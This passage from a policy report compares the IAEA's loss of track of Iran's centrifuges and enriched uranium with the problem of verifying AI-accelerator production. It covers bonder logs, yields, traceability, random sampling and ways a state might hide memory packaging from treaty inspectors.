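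This monitoring could not account for machines that Iran had made earlier. In 2013 Iran had 1,008 IR-2ms installed and had prepared space for about 2,000 more. Albright and Burkhard report that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the additional machines it built. They estimate that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms could produce enough uranium for a bomb in 3.1 months, using feed from elsewhere.

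### How inspectors lost track of the machines

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. Iran stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the remaining equipment that the IAEA used for surveillance under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made and where they are. The agency does not expect to restore that record.

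Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so the agency had a good count of the centrifuges there, but it did not know how many Iran had in total. Before the Israeli and US attacks of June 2025, the declared plants held 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges.

The attacks also ended that count. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July. The Institute estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that some probably survived. A September 2025 agreement to resume inspections lasted ten weeks before Iran declared it void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

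The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) says the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or the size and whereabouts of its enriched uranium. The last estimate, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. At Iran Watch's rate of about 34 kg per bomb, that would be enough for 13 bombs.

With such a stock, one cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges could do the remaining 96 SWU for a bomb in about two months, before allowing for losses. This assumes that each machine produces about 3.6 SWU a year, the figure Albright and Burkhard use. The cascade would contain less than 1% of the machines inspectors had counted before the war.

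The situation had not improved by November 2026. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Also in November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

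### Centrifuges and packaging tools compared

| Factor | Iran's centrifuges | Packaging tools |
|---|---|---|
| Output per machine | 0.74–0.89 SWU a year for an IR-1 since 2011 | 250–1,000 dies an hour for a bonder |
| Product | Kilograms of uranium at a measured enrichment | Accelerators that need anywhere from 32 to 96 die placements |
| Losses | About 20% in processing (assumed) | 12–52% across stacking and packaging |
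| Decisive equipment | Centrifuges | Bonders, interposer lines and substrate lines |
| Declared output | About 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year | Millions of accelerators |
| Machines for one violation in a year | 5,060 IR-1s, from natural uranium | 2–6 bonders, for 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators |
| Effect of stored inputs | 3.5% uranium removes three-quarters of the work | Finished memory stacks remove the need for bonders |

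Centrifuge output is easier to estimate than bonder output because an IR-1 centrifuge does the same job on the same gas for years, while a bonder's speed and yield change with each new product. But the range of output estimates for the IR-1 was once as wide as the range for bonders is now. It narrowed when analysts had several years of data on how much material entered and left the cascades and how many centrifuges were running. No inspectorate has collected such data for a bonding line.

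Enriched uranium is also easier to check than accelerators. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of it and measure its enrichment, and material at 90% is plainly not power-reactor fuel. A hidden accelerator may be identical to the declared ones made on the same line.

Iran was a fairly easy case in one respect, because its legitimate production was small. Fuelling its one power reactor for a year would take about 100,000 SWU. If Iran had enriched on that scale, diverting 4% of a year's work would have been enough for one bomb, and inspectors would have faced a problem closer to finding 26,000 accelerators among millions.

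The difference in the number of machines is a harder problem. Missing 50 IR-1 centrifuges would barely change a breakout estimate from natural uranium, but missing 50 bonders could mean missing 260,000 accelerators, the largest test quantity. Small undercounts of centrifuges become similarly serious only once a state has a stock of highly enriched uranium, as Iran now does.

### What transfers to packaging

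A count of packaging tools can set a worst-case time for producing accelerators, as a centrifuge count does for bombs. If bonder speed, utilization and both yields are at their high values, 100 bonders could supply memory for about 19,000 accelerators a day. At that rate, they would need a day and a half to supply the middle test quantity and two weeks to supply the largest. The plant would need about eight more weeks to finish and ship the accelerators.

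Negotiators could start from a target time and work out how many bonders to allow, as they did with centrifuges in the Iran deal. To keep the time for the largest quantity above a year, an agreement could allow a state at most three bonders. To do the same for the middle quantity, it would have to allow none, because a single bonder could build that much memory in under five months. Even limits this low would need a cap on stored memory, for the same reason the Iran deal needed a cap on enriched uranium.

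Monitoring how a state gets its machines matters as much as counting the installed ones. For packaging tools, this would mean monitoring the few companies that make bonders, and perhaps their suppliers of bond heads, much as inspectors monitor rotor and bellows production for centrifuges. Judging by Iran's IR-2ms, such monitoring should begin before a state has time to build a reserve. It also has to be continuous. Inspectors kept counting installed centrifuges for four years after Iran shut them out of its workshops, but they could not determine from those counts what the workshops had made since then.

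Counting centrifuges at known plants also did little to reveal unknown ones. In August 2009 inspectors recorded 8,308 centrifuges at Natanz, but that count gave no sign of Fordow, a tunnel plant with room for 3,000 more. President Barack Obama revealed Fordow's existence the following month, citing what the United States knew, according to FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that nuclear inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that inspectors now rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

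The same is probably true of a hidden packaging line, which would be far smaller than Fordow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats national intelligence as a separate layer of verification that a state may be able to use without anyone's cooperation. But other countries find such evidence hard to check, so a government that learned of a secret line this way might struggle to convince them.

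## How plant records and inspections narrow the estimate

The uncertainty band for the 100-bonder site is wide because the verifier has to guess numbers that the plant can record. Bonder speed accounts for 70% of the variance, utilization for 21%, and yields and the tool count for the rest. Inspectors with limited access should therefore ask for the machines' logs first.

### Bond counts

Many chip-making machines report to a factory computer through a standard interface called GEM (Generic Equipment Model). According to SEMI (2024), they send event notices, alarms, and regular readings of conditions such as temperature. The computer can also load a recipe, the machine's instructions for a process, and it receives a notice whenever an operator creates, edits or deletes one.

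A log with one entry per die would replace the assumed rate of 500 dies an hour with a count. It would also remove the need to estimate utilization and the number of tools, since the total number of bonds already reflects how many machines ran and for how long. At the central values, 100 bonders place 285 million dies a year, or nine a second, so the log would take little storage.

The hardware for this exists. Besi's specification for a two-headed TC bonder, *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, lists a GEM interface and a separate bonding profile for each layer of a stack. The bonder's top speed of 1,000 dies an hour matches the upper end of Patel's range. But tracking of individual components is optional, so some plants may not have it.

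The plant keeps the logs, and a cheating plant would want them to show too few bonds. Inspectors could check the logs against the shortest cycle the recipe allows. The Besi machine heats by 200 °C per second and cools by 100 °C per second, so going from 80 °C to 300 °C and back takes at least 3.3 seconds. The shortest possible cycle is that time plus the recipe's holding time and the time for movements. If the logs showed a machine running much slower than that, inspectors could ask why.

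Inspectors could also install their own power meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using power sensors to check what AI chips are doing, and the same idea might work on a bonder. Its heads heat and cool for every die, so its power draw should rise and fall with each bond. A meter could count bonds without revealing the recipe, although this would need testing on real machines.

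### Working hours

SEMI's E116 standard tracks whether a machine is idle, busy or blocked. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model* shows how factory software converts these states into the E10 categories of standby, productive time and unscheduled downtime. According to SEMI, E116 can also be used to derive a machine's state from the states of its main modules. This matters for a two-headed bonder, which may count as busy while one head is broken.

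Besi says its machine has more than 95% uptime, but uptime normally means that a machine is able to run, even if it has no dies to bond, so a machine with that uptime could still have 65% utilization. Inspectors could check the hours a plant declares against staff rosters, electricity bills and the supplier's repair records. Rosters are especially useful because they show the number of shifts, which can change output by a factor of four.

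### Yields and traceability

The memory maker's test records show how many stacks passed. At the central values, the site starts 23.7 million stacks a year, of which 19.0 million pass and 4.7 million fail. The packaging plant, which often belongs to another company, can confirm how many good stacks it received. Inspectors can then ask to see the 4.7 million failed stacks or proof of their destruction.

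An operator who wanted to hide stacks would record good ones as failures, so inspectors should retest some of the rejects. If 5% of the rejects worked, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one working stack. Inspectors must also test at lower speeds, since a state might accept slower stacks that Nvidia would reject.

The best evidence on packaging yield is unit-level traceability, which links each finished chip to its parts. Amkor's *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability ULT in Automotive Packaging* (2020) describes a system that identifies a chip electrically or from a barcode on top. The chip's record lists each die's source wafer and its position on that wafer, the substrate and the machines used. Cadence, which sells chip design software, lists a device-ID command among HBM3's test functions. If the ID is unique to each stack, inspectors could identify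 the memory inside a finished accelerator without taking it apart.

SEMI's E142 standard provides a common format for these links. It can also tie each device to its process conditions and raw materials, according to Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*. But Sun (2026) reports in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that wafer-test machines often number wafer positions differently from E142, which makes it hard to match a die's test result to its package. A SEMI task force planned to vote on a solution in August and September 2026.

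The records may be split among several companies. One SEMI proposal has foundries send die reports directly to the chip designer, because the designer may not want the packaging company to know what each die does. Inspectors would then have to gather evidence from several companies, but anyone trying to deceive them would also have to falsify records at more than one company.

### The number of tools

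Since 2023, the GEM standard has required each machine to report its supplier and serial number. Inspectors can compare these with the supplier's sales records if they also find out what each machine does. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* claims more than 500 TC bonders installed in mass production. That is as many as the central estimate for all HBM bonders in use in 2025, so a large share of ASMPT's machines probably package processors.

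### Film, underfill and bond heads

Purchases of consumables are an independent check on the bond count because other companies hold the sales records. A plant that uses bonding film needs a piece for every die, so 285 million dies a year, each about 11 × 11 mm, would take roughly 34,000 square metres, not counting offcuts. Making another 26,000 accelerators would take 400 square metres more, an increase of 1.2% that could easily be mistaken for waste.

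Inspectors could use film purchases to detect a large error in the logs, such as the omission of a quarter of all bonds. Memory makers do not appear to publish how much film or underfill they buy, so inspectors would need the suppliers' invoices. They could compare the invoices with the amounts used inside the plant, since software such as that described in PDF Solutions' *AssemblyOps Datasheet 2026* (2026) logs the consumables used at each step.

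The right consumable to track depends on the process. A reflow line uses moulding compound, which fills many stacks at once, so it is a better guide to the number of stacks than to the number of dies. ASMPT expects HBM to move towards hybrid bonding, and a plant that switched would buy less film without making less memory.

Bond heads wear out, so spare parts give another rough count. Suppose a head's heater lasts a million bonds. The site would then need about 285 new heaters a year, or between 220 and 410 if the true lifetime could be 30% longer or shorter. The supplier could narrow this range by recording how many bonds each head makes. E10 provides a precedent, as it now allows measures of wear such as the number of pulses from a laser, according to Sun's *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)*.

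### Inspection methods proposed for chip plants

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspecting and continuously monitoring chip plants as highly feasible within a year, using methods such as human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. It rates tracking raw materials and parts as moderately feasible, in one to three years, but says raw materials may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. These ratings are for chip production in general. Packaging may be harder to monitor because, according to SEMI, it involves more manual work and has smaller automation budgets than wafer fabrication.

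*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a chain of custody, a record of where each AI chip is and who owns it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would check random samples, perhaps using cameras and IDs that are hard to fake. The paper considers this less technically demanding than its other hardware methods, although chips already in circulation would be a challenge. It treats cameras in data centres, supplier information and financial audits as supplements, because each is limited in scope or possible to circumvent. The two papers are compatible, since a method can be easy to introduce and still fail against a determined state.

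Random sampling could find a diversion that is far too small for an output estimate to reveal. If a fraction f of items is missing, the chance that a random sample of n items includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the 100-bonder site diverts the memory for 26,000 of its 2.3 million accelerators, or about 1.2% of its good stacks. Inspectors choose stacks at random from the memory tester's list and ask where each one is. A sample of 260 would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted stack.

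The sample has to come from a list of inputs, because a secret accelerator isn't on the list of finished products and inspectors could check that whole list without finding it. The method also assumes that the plant can't alter the input list and that inspectors can trace stacks into accelerators already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a determined state could fake basic serial numbers, and estimates that secure chip IDs will take one to three years.

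### The band at three levels of access

The next table gives recalculated estimates for the 100 bonders. The first column repeats the original band, whose median is 2.0 million accelerators a year because its ranges extend further below the central values than above them. Nobody has published an audit of a bonding line, so the errors in the other two columns are assumed and the results are only illustrative. Both columns also assume that the errors are independent and that the records confirm the central values, which give 2.25 million accelerators a year. The last row uses 2.25 million as the declared output in every column.

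| | Outside observation only | Declared data with spot checks | Continuous machine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds per hour | ×/÷2.0 | ×/÷1.15 | ×/÷1.01 (total bond count) |
| Utilization | ×/÷1.46 | ×/÷1.10 | Included in bond count |
| Stack yield | ×/÷1.22 | ×/÷1.08 | ×/÷1.01 |
| Packaging yield | ×/÷1.11 | ×/÷1.03 | ×/÷1.005 |
| Tools | ×/÷1.10 | ×/÷1.02 | Included in bond count |
| **Combined error** | ×/÷2.3 | ×/÷1.21 | ×/÷1.015 |
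| **Median accelerators per year** | 2.0 million | 2.25 million | 2.25 million |
| **90% band** | 0.9–4.5 million | 1.9–2.7 million | 2.22–2.29 million |
| **Hidden accelerators needed for 95% detection** | About 10 million | About 1 million | About 70,000 |

Spot checks remove most of the uncertainty, but the detection limit is still about four times the largest test quantity, 260,000 accelerators. Continuous records would make 260,000 accelerators detectable, but not the middle test quantity, 26,000.

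A cheating plant's errors would not be independent. With spot checks, it could understate every factor by the full amount in the table without any single figure looking wrong. Its declared output would then be 30% too low, hiding about 700,000 accelerators. With continuous records, the same method would hide about 55,000.

### Trade secrets, costs and forged records

Recipes and yields are among a memory maker's most valuable secrets, and some of the data in the logs belongs to others. Equipment suppliers agree with each customer on which machine data can be shared, according to SEMI, so a plant that opened its logs to inspectors might break a contract. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar problem for governments, which may believe that the transparency needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

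Inspectors don't need most of this information. To estimate output, they need the number of bonds but not the temperatures, and a digital fingerprint of each recipe would show whether it had changed without revealing its contents. For more sensitive data, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests secured computers that take in confidential records and release only a small result, such as whether a declaration is correct. The paper proposes these computers for AI models and code. Adding up bonds and test results is much simpler, so it should be easier to do securely.

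Neutral inspectors might also help. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend independent verification authorities to check that nobody has tampered with chips during manufacture, and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. But a neutral body may take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national inspection office could hire citizens of third countries. The host could also escort inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control.

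The loss of civilian production depends on how often inspectors stop the line. They can read logs without interrupting it, but halting all 100 bonders for one productive hour would mean about 400 fewer accelerators, and closing the site for a day to take an inventory would mean about 6,200 fewer. Inspectors could reduce the loss by checking machines during scheduled maintenance.

The hardest objection to using plant records is that the inspected party controls them. A separate SEMI standard for data collection gives each user a direct channel that can read from a machine but not control it, so inspectors could receive data without going through the plant's computer. But the channel can't retrieve past data, and a plant might tamper with the machine itself, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with readings from their own meters and with deliveries of dies, film and finished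 stacks.

This comparison is most convincing when the other records come from abroad. A government could order all its own companies to falsify their books consistently, but it would have much less control over a Japanese film supplier or a Korean bonder supplier. In a country that makes its own bonders, materials and memory, inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers.

### Tools outside the declared plants

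Records from declared plants cover only the tools in those plants. A state could give inspectors complete, accurate logs from the 100 bonders while two to six other machines built the middle test quantity at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips, and a search for undeclared bonders would need the same methods.

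Suppliers' records could help find hidden machines, much as monitoring the makers of centrifuge parts would help find a secret enrichment plant. But if a heater lasts a million bonds, a hidden machine placing 500 dies an hour at 60% utilization would need only two or three replacement heaters a year. The state could take these from a declared plant's spare parts.
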